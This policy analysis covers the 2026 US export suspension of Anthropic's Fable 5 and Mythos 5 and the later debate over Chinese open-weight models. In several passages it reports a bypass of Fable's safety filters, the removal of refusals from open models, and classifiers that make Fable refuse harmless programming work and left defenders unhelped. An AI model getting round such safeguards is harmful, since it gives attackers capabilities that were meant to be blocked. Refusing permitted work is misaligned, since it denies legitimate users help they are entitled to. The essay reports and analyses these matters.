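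The order dates from Friday, June 12. Bloomberg's copy of the letter bears that date, and Lutnick later called it "the June 12 letter" in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Some outlets give June 13 instead. KOCPC, a Taiwanese site, probably did so because it was already Saturday in Taiwan when the letter arrived. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* misdates the Friday as June 13.

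Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models, while its older models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

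On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, and to those organisations' foreign employees and its own. He kept the power to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

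### The case for acting first

Officials had a better case for the order than Lutnick's unexplained letter suggests. According to Anthropic, Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable was the same model with filters. A way past the filters might have given hostile governments something close to Mythos. On June 12, nobody could be sure how much further an attacker could take the Amazon researchers' method.

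The government may also have tried persuasion first. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown officials a bypass that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this account alongside Anthropic's. If Sacks was right about the danger, publishing the evidence would have shown attackers what to try.

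The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice because officials can stop the transfer first and settle the technical argument later. Fable's users regained access within three weeks, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid. Supporters can also defend the order's breadth, since a spy barred from buying access in China could have bought it through a company elsewhere.

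The evidence made public since then mostly favours Anthropic. The company repeated the Amazon test on eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

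Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, adds that Amazon did not claim to have unlocked what makes Mythos unusual. He says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos can search a huge program for hours and then write complete, working attacks.

The government may have known more than it revealed. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He didn't say what it found. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that officials had good secret evidence, but the published evidence doesn't justify shutting down the models.

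The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier for Fable that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often, so the order still inconveniences ordinary users.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The 2018 Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

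The second ground had some factual support, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), because the models' reported hacking abilities would interest those services. But Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using that ground to restrict every foreigner in every country. Lutnick did not explain how access by, for example, a Canadian programmer was connected to Chinese military intelligence.

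Both grounds also require that letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it. Fable's weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic and its partners. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the export rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

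The Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar conclusion from the regulations on deemed exports, which apply only when someone "releases" technology. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology itself, so potential access isn't enough. The department could reply that rivals can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

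Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a better argument for the government. If a model's answer helps someone build a hacking tool that the regulations control, the answer may be controlled technology too. That could justify withholding such answers from foreigners. It would justify cutting foreigners off from the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their answers. Anthropic's argument is weakest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them access probably releases technology.

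Anthropic might also have invoked the exception for published software, an argument the Harvard Law Review considers plausible. The exception fits a hosted model awkwardly, because the public could use Fable but couldn't obtain a copy. Still, the government would have trouble arguing both that every user received the model and that Anthropic had not made it public. The argument would not help with Mythos, which only approved organisations could use.

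Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible at first sight, and the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The objections seem stronger for ordinary users than for employees with access to the weights. But in November the department extended its export rules to rented chips on a similarly disputed basis, so it has not become more cautious about claiming power over remote access.

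### What evidence and hearing the government owed

Ordinary export law gives companies few procedural rights. Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and judicial review, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Kessler said "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive.

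The power to control emerging technologies may require additional procedural steps. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had completed the interagency review and public notice that they read the 2018 Act as requiring. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the concern and had a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted.

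Legion LegalTech, an American company, lost access to Fable, which its developers in Canada were using to build software for lawyers. On June 23 it sued to overturn the order, arguing that no existing export category covers access to hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. No court appears to have ruled on the government's theory, so BIS could use it again.

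Stamos contrasts the order with aviation safety. When American regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

Congress could create such a process without making officials wait during an emergency. For example, it could let them suspend a hosted model at once but require them to show the developer the evidence in confidence and defend the order before a judge within a few days. Attackers would not see the evidence, and the developer could point out that eight other models produce the same result.

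### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler then told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the scheme. Developers that have watched a competitor lose its best product over a weekend are unlikely to regard the testing as voluntary. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

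The lack of a published standard also makes favouritism hard to detect, because a company can't tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that February, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, since they may have treated it differently because it refused to act.

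Lutnick's explanation for the improved relations did little to remove the suspicion. He said in September that the administration trusted Anthropic again because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### Nationality and identity checks

The order divided people by citizenship and residence, regardless of what they did. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to offer it to Americans alone, but the order barred a British engineer in San Francisco who worked on the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter partly corrected this by exempting foreign employees at Anthropic and the approved organisations.

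To comply without shutting the models down, Anthropic would have needed to check every user's nationality. Many users would never have dealt with Anthropic directly, because other companies build its models into their own software. A hospital with Fable in its records system, for example, might have had to ask its nurses for their passports. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the restricted models, even indirectly.

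Anthropic had already changed its privacy policy so that, from July 8, it could ask individual subscribers for identity documents and biometric data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that the company might be preparing to readmit only Americans. The timing is weak evidence for this, since KOCPC dates the change to June 8, four days before the order. The theory also fits poorly with Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, which lists driver's licences among the accepted documents, because in most American states they do not show whether the holder is a citizen. When Fable returned, it was available to users worldwide.

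Nationality checks would be a large loss of privacy even if a provider handled the documents carefully. Someone who asks a model about an illness or an immigration problem may not want those questions linked to a passport, and an undocumented immigrant would have particular reason to avoid using the model.

### The security experts' letter

Stamos organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, dated June 14, to ask the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening and nearly 150 by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Signatories included Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Sophos chief executive Joe Levy. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that no risk justified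 the order, which had taken the best models away from defenders.

The immediate loss to defenders was probably smaller than that suggests. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and its classifiers already blocked many legitimate security requests. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8. The organisations using Mythos to search their own software lost more because they had no equally capable replacement.

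The experts' worry about the precedent is more convincing. A model can't write secure code unless it can recognise insecure code, so a government that bans models for finding flaws could ban almost any good programming model. Developers might respond by making their models refuse more security work, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. Defenders would then have more trouble getting help in an emergency, which happened to Hugging Face a month later.

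### How Zhipu used the order

On June 13, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2. The company cited the order as evidence that customers can't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. By the following Tuesday, anyone could download the weights. Zhipu can hardly have built the model in response to the order. The rise in its share price doesn't show how many customers switched, since investors may simply have liked the model, but it does suggest that Lutnick had given a competitor free publicity.

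Others made the same pitch. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as offering advanced abilities "without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Stamos expects companies to keep an open model at least as a backup. That seems sensible for any business that could not operate if its provider suddenly had to withdraw a model.

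### Why a downloaded model would have stayed on

Anthropic could switch Fable off because it hosted the model. If it had instead posted the weights on June 9, thousands of people could have copied them before Lutnick's letter arrived three days later. He could still have pressed Anthropic and American hosting companies to take the file down and stop running the model. That would have cut off many users, since few people own enough hardware for a model of that size. Foreign governments and large companies that already had copies could have kept running the model.

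Anthropic's new classifier would not have applied to those copies either. The department would also have had a weak legal claim over the published file because of section 734.7. Export law therefore gives the government more control over a hosted model than over an open one, although the open one is harder to contain.

Safety advocates think the June shutdown shows why control over the weights matters. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks claimed, the government and Anthropic could have stopped most misuse the same evening and fixed the fault for every user.

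Supporters of open models think the same event shows why people need copies that nobody can switch off. A few officials took a tool away from users all over the world, on evidence they did not publish and without giving those users a say. A hospital in Canada or a law firm in Ohio could have kept using a model it had downloaded.

Both sides are right that hosting lets officials cut off access to a model. They disagree about whether officials are more likely to use that power to stop a disaster or to misuse it, and one 18-day suspension is too little evidence to settle that. But users can get the protection they want without developers publishing the most dangerous models. An open model several months behind the best is good enough to keep most businesses running during a shutdown. If Congress required evidence and prompt judicial review for each suspension, users would also have less to fear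 from relying on a hosted model.

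## Chinese open models and the 2026 dispute over restricting them

The strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council. A business that wants a backup in case the US government shuts off another hosted model will therefore often choose a Chinese open-weight model. In July 2026, within weeks of lifting the June order, American officials were considering whether to restrict the Chinese models too.

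### Kimi K3 and the worries it set off

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and, according to theCUBE Research, published the weights on July 27. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026. It cost far less to use than its American rivals, and investors began to doubt that the American lead would last.

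Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips and of distilling American models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called distillation theft and said the government could impose sanctions for it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration had also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Other options were to make American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, or only to advise people not to use the models.

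Officials and companies tended to argue about these measures as if they answered a single danger, but they concern at least four.

One concern is that a criminal will download a capable model, remove its refusals and use it to attack somebody, and the harm to the victim is the same wherever the model was made. A joint November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cites break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to press accounts, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. The report adds that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model about as good at building complete attacks as Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six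 months in hacking, although the five-month gap in this comparison is only one month shorter.

The complaint about distillation concerns how a developer built its model. The House report says Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks (which hide where a request comes from) to collect the outputs of American models in bulk. K3 is a doubtful example. Techdirt (2026), a technology policy site, reports that several people it consulted couldn't see how Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, as some claimed. The public had been able to use Fable for only about 18 days before K3's launch, though Moonshot could still have used older American models. Distillation causes the American company the same loss whether the developer that copied its model publishes the weights or keeps them private.

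The concern about dependence is that American firms will build on Chinese models and find them hard to replace. The House report compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly apt, because a downloaded model keeps running without its developer's help, and a firm that uses one depends on the developer mainly for the next version. But the report is right that models are harder to trace than network equipment, because people can adapt and rename them. Developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Just Security.

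The last worry is competition. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports from the House investigation that American hosted models can cost up to 30 times as much per word fragment as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure could understate their use because it leaves out models that companies run on their own machines. It could also overstate their use because developers on OpenRouter are probably more likely than most to look for a cheap model.

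A measure that deals with one of these worries may do nothing about another. Stopping Airbnb from using Qwen to answer customers would reduce its dependence on Alibaba and bring American developers some business, but a ransomware gang could still use the model.

### Two statements and their sponsors

On July 24 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open models. Nvidia (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both posted copies on their websites, and accounts differ on which of them organised it. The letter had 25 signatories at first and 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed after their absence had drawn attention. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on July 27 in a post on the company's website.

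The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open models as a category. He also thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

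Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever built it, and Microsoft rents out computers to run models on. Hugging Face hosts the files, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that want cheap models to build on. Anthropic, on the other side, sells hosted access and has released no open-weight model. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his goal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Business interests could plausibly have influenced Anthropic's position, but the same is true of the signatories, and neither side's motives show which claims are true.

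### Whether openness makes models safer

The letter claims that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

Each is partly right, because finding a weakness and fixing it are separate tasks. Outside researchers learn things from weights that they couldn't learn through a hosted service, such as how easily someone can remove a model's refusals. Their discoveries can improve the next model, open or closed, but can't repair the copies already in circulation. The letter's comparison with open-source software omits this limitation.

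Safety researchers can also benefit from open models without every model being open. Much of what they have learned about removable safeguards came from models well behind the best. If a government withheld one unusually dangerous model, they would lose the chance to study its particular abilities, though supervised access could allow some of that work. They would lose far more from a general ban on open weights.

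The argument about single points of failure seems harder to answer. The June shutdown cut off every user of two models at once. Amodei agrees that open weights give customers more control, but he does not discuss that kind of failure in his post.

### Defenders, attackers and biology

The signatories say defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, to detect and rehearse attacks. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

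Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is the letter's best example. After hosted American models refused to help, GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, according to The Next Web. But GLM-5.2 wasn't comparable in ability to the models that carried out the attack. The case therefore supports a narrower claim, that defenders need a reasonably good model that won't refuse them. Banning Chinese weights without arranging a substitute would make such a model harder to find.

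The South Korean bank attacks suggest the opposite, but not conclusively, because the attacker may have used DeepSeek's hosted service. One rescue and one series of break-ins can't show who gains more overall. Techdirt notes that publishing open-source code has tended to get flaws fixed faster, and complains that Amodei's post gives little evidence that AI is different. The complaint is reasonable, but the signatories also give little evidence, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment counts against the software analogy.

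Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence takes years even at best. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production, as an example. By comparison, software makers can usually fix a flaw much sooner.

The letter doesn't mention biology. Its claim about defenders refers only to cybersecurity, so a reader could accept that claim and still want to restrict a model that is good at designing pathogens.

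Techdirt calls the talk of weaponised viruses fear-mongering. The mid-2025 laboratory trial gives that view some support, because language models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but the participants used models older and weaker than K3. The difference between attack and defence doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. That difference matters only if models become good enough to help an attacker, in which case publishing the weights more widely won't produce vaccines any sooner.

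### Testing a file that nobody can recall

Amodei proposes three alternatives to a ban: tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Developers would have to test for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He says testing, rather than prior opinion, should determine whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

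A rule that required the same test for open and closed models would not affect them equally. If a hosted model passes and later turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it and fix it. Released weights can't be recalled, so testers have to predict what the model will do after strangers have fine-tuned it and connected it to tools that don't exist yet. Testers who take this seriously will demand a larger margin of safety from open models, which may be justified.

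Amodei also doesn't explain what would happen to a model that failed. If the developer could still publish it with the results on record, the rule would be a disclosure duty, which American courts would probably tolerate. If failure barred publication, the rule would in effect be a licensing requirement. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Drafters lose little by following that advice, since the protections, including deadlines, published standards and judicial review, would be good practice anyway.

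Techdirt summarises Amodei's position as opposing a ban while seeking to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". That criticism is of his proposals as a whole. Techdirt objects less strongly to the testing proposal alone, warning that a legal requirement to test can turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford, which would protect them from smaller rivals.

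The standard for passing the tests seems to matter more than their cost. Amodei speaks favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and a company that can train a model like K3 can pay for tests. But if developers had to prove that an open model's safeguards would survive determined fine-tuning, none could currently do so, and the test would work as a ban. Many open models would pass if developers had to show only that the altered model adds little to what people can already do.

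Techdirt also asks why distillation is on the list, since a test would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. This overlooks Amodei's main fear. He worries less about misuse by criminals than about an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States and using it for military superiority or repression, which no release test would prevent. Distillation is relevant to that fear but, as he says himself, open weights are not. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal remedies only for unlawful copying. Amodei also says he wants targeted remedies, so the remaining disagreement is about which copying they should cover.

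The largest difficulty for a testing law is foreign developers. British and American testers examined K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights, but they could not have stopped publication in China if it had failed. Amodei says effective testing would have to be global, and thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Without that cooperation, an American testing law would bind American open developers fully and Chinese ones only where they distribute their models in the United States. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, nonetheless prefers mandatory tests for every model to a ban on Chinese ones, because the danger comes from what a model can do. That is the better principle, but the government would need some way to enforce a failing grade against a model such as K3.

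### What a ban could reach

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the ban would apply to.

| Target of the ban | Liberty it mainly burdens | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that host the weights | Publishing and receiving information | Download from a foreign site or copy files from each other |
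| Cloud firms that run the model | Research and business by people without their own chips | Rent chips abroad, or run a renamed version |
| Use by private companies | Choice of tools, and clients' privacy if the alternatives are hosted | Buy a product with the model hidden inside |
| Government agencies and contractors | Very little, unless the rule covers a contractor's other work | Fail to notice a component |
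| Private downloads and possession | Use of one's own computer, privacy and receiving information | Keep quiet about it |

An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban on hosting sites and cloud firms would work better than sceptics think. People would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law can reach those services. The essay compares the objection that only criminals would still have the models to the one made against gun bans, which many governments have adopted anyway.

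The argument is fairly good for the largest models. K3 needs so many chips that most people who want to run it have to rent them from providers that have records of their customers. The argument is much weaker for a model that fits on a gaming PC. Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, outside American control, and anyone with a copy can pass it on while keeping their own, as the distributors of PGP did in the 1990s. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

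Hosting sites would also have to decide which files a ban covers. Any further training changes a file's digital fingerprint, so a list of banned fingerprints would miss every altered copy. Cursor, an American programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained". Banning such models would affect thousands of products whose owners may not know where the weights came from, but if they were exempt, people could avoid the ban by making a small change to a banned model.

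Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models. The list mainly restricts what Americans supply to a listed company, not what they obtain from it. Zhipu is already listed, and Americans have kept downloading its GLM models. A listing might deter Moonshot's American customers and partners, but the weights would remain available.

Sanctions could go further by forbidding payments to the company or contracts with it, but they would have less effect on weights that are free to download. Congress has barred presidents from using emergency economic powers to block imports of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exception when they stopped President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Whether weights count as informational material is as uncertain as whether they count as speech.

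Congress could legislate instead, as it did in 2024 when it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because the app let China collect data on a very large number of Americans. That reason applies quite well to Moonshot's hosted service, but not to a copy of K3 on an American server, which sends Moonshot nothing unless somebody has set it up to do so. To restrict such copies, the government would have to argue that the model has hidden flaws or is useful to attackers, and would need evidence for either claim.

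A ban on Chinese models could extend to individual users. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have prohibited importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. Its penalties came from export law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. If downloading a file counts as importing it, a student who downloaded R1 out of curiosity could have committed a serious crime. Congress has not passed the bill. Officials could enforce such a rule against individuals only by searching or monitoring their computers, or by making an example of the few who talked about using the models. Of the measures in the table, this one would restrict liberty the most and be the easiest to evade.

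A ban on company use would be easier to enforce, since firms have auditors, suppliers and employees who might report them. But the firms that obeyed would be the ones least likely to misuse a model, so the ban makes sense only as a response to dependence or competition. Brookings argues that it would fail for those purposes too. It compares such a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, and warns that other countries would retaliate.

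Governments can also discourage use without forbidding it. The podcast AI Security Ops describes how procurement rules and hosting restrictions could add up to a "soft ban". This already seems to be happening. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Nobody had ordered the company to phase them out. Such pressure is hard to challenge in court because there is no rule to strike down.

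### What Washington did

On August 4 the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The government did not plan to publish the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed models and expressly did not restrict open models after their release.

Reports differed slightly on Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that the framework exempted American open models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, says officials told companies that it would not cover Chinese open models either. The second account fits the definition better, since a framework limited to closed models excludes K3 regardless of where it was developed. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials also told the industry at the same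 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, so the exemption may not last.

The exemption is defensible given the limits on government power. A voluntary scheme relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that China doesn't care about that. The exemption also spares open developers a pre-release check that courts might treat as a prior restraint if it became compulsory. But it is backwards on safety, because officials would examine closed models, which companies can still correct after release, and skip open models, which nobody can. The difficulty of influencing China also doesn't explain why American open models are exempt. OpenAI showed with gpt-oss that a developer can test an open model before release, and officials could have invited others to do the same. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to Axios that the administration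 was more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. But that month it made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The House committees issued their report on November 20, after a seven-month investigation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they wanted to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and to have operators of critical infrastructure remove such models from sensitive functions.

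These recommendations restrict liberty much less than a general ban. A government may choose its own software, and caution is reasonable in a power station's control room. But there is little evidence of a specific danger. The report warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren calls this warning "a bit handwavy", since the same could be true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies under investigation, said it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats, precautions that also protect against faulty American models.

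In the same week, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would require US companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. Airbnb, which it would affect, said that its AI runs overwhelmingly on American models and that it uses Chinese ones only through American providers.

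A disclosure rule would leave everyone free to download and run any model. American courts are also fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses state plain facts about their products, though less so if the government's purpose is to shame them. The practical problem is again altered models, since a firm that buys a customer-service program may not know that its supplier started from Qwen. Customers also wouldn't learn from a notice about Chinese AI whether their data leaves the country, which is what they most need to know. Officials may find the rule awkward to apply to themselves, since Reuters found an Alibaba model on a federal website that helps people search proposed regulations.

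### Beijing's own door

China, too, has promoted open models while apparently considering restrictions on them. On July 17, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. A week later, 21 Asian and Pacific economies, including the United States, endorsed open-source AI with strong security in a statement issued in Chengdu, China. On the same day, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

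A proposal for new export controls followed. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets it as a sign that Beijing wants others to know it can close off the supply, but is not doing so now. Chinese companies have also been tightening their licence terms. The House report says some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Chinese controls, like American ones, could not recall a published file. If Beijing stopped exporting K3's successor, a start-up in Nairobi that had downloaded K3 could keep using it, but the model would fall behind competitors' models and get no official fixes. Start-ups and research institutions outside the United States and China have the most to lose, since they can't train a replacement or vote for the officials who decide. If Washington restricted hosting and Beijing restricted export, they would have only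 the copies they had already made. That risk, like the June shutdown, gives them a reason to keep local copies.

It also weakens the claim that American restrictions would be pointless because China will publish anyway. That has been true so far, but it depends on a policy that Beijing could reverse. The two governments might even agree to withhold the same dangerous models. This would address misuse better than a ban by either alone, but it would also give them joint control over which models the rest of the world may run.

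### Paying for an American alternative

The House committees' most constructive proposal is a national programme to build American open-weight models. It would offer developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, and federal agencies as customers. It would also give them access to leading American models for training, in effect a legal form of distillation. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against this access. Meta, Nvidia and other American developers already have open models, but he considers them worse than the Chinese ones.

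The Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation in New York, has instead suggested protecting AI companies from antitrust law in return for releasing models openly on a schedule. A known date would give defenders time to prepare, as in the defenders-first policy that Commey modelled, and would give users a dependable supply of models to run themselves. But a date fixed in advance would apply regardless of what a model turned out to be able to do, so the deal would need an exception for models that fail a safety test. Excusing large companies from antitrust law could also entrench the few firms whose power open release is supposed to limit.

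Both ideas address dependence and competition without forbidding anyone to publish or download anything, which makes them easier to reconcile with civil liberties than any of the bans. They don't address misuse, because an American open model as capable as K3 would be just as useful to the person who attacked the South Korean banks and could not be recalled either.
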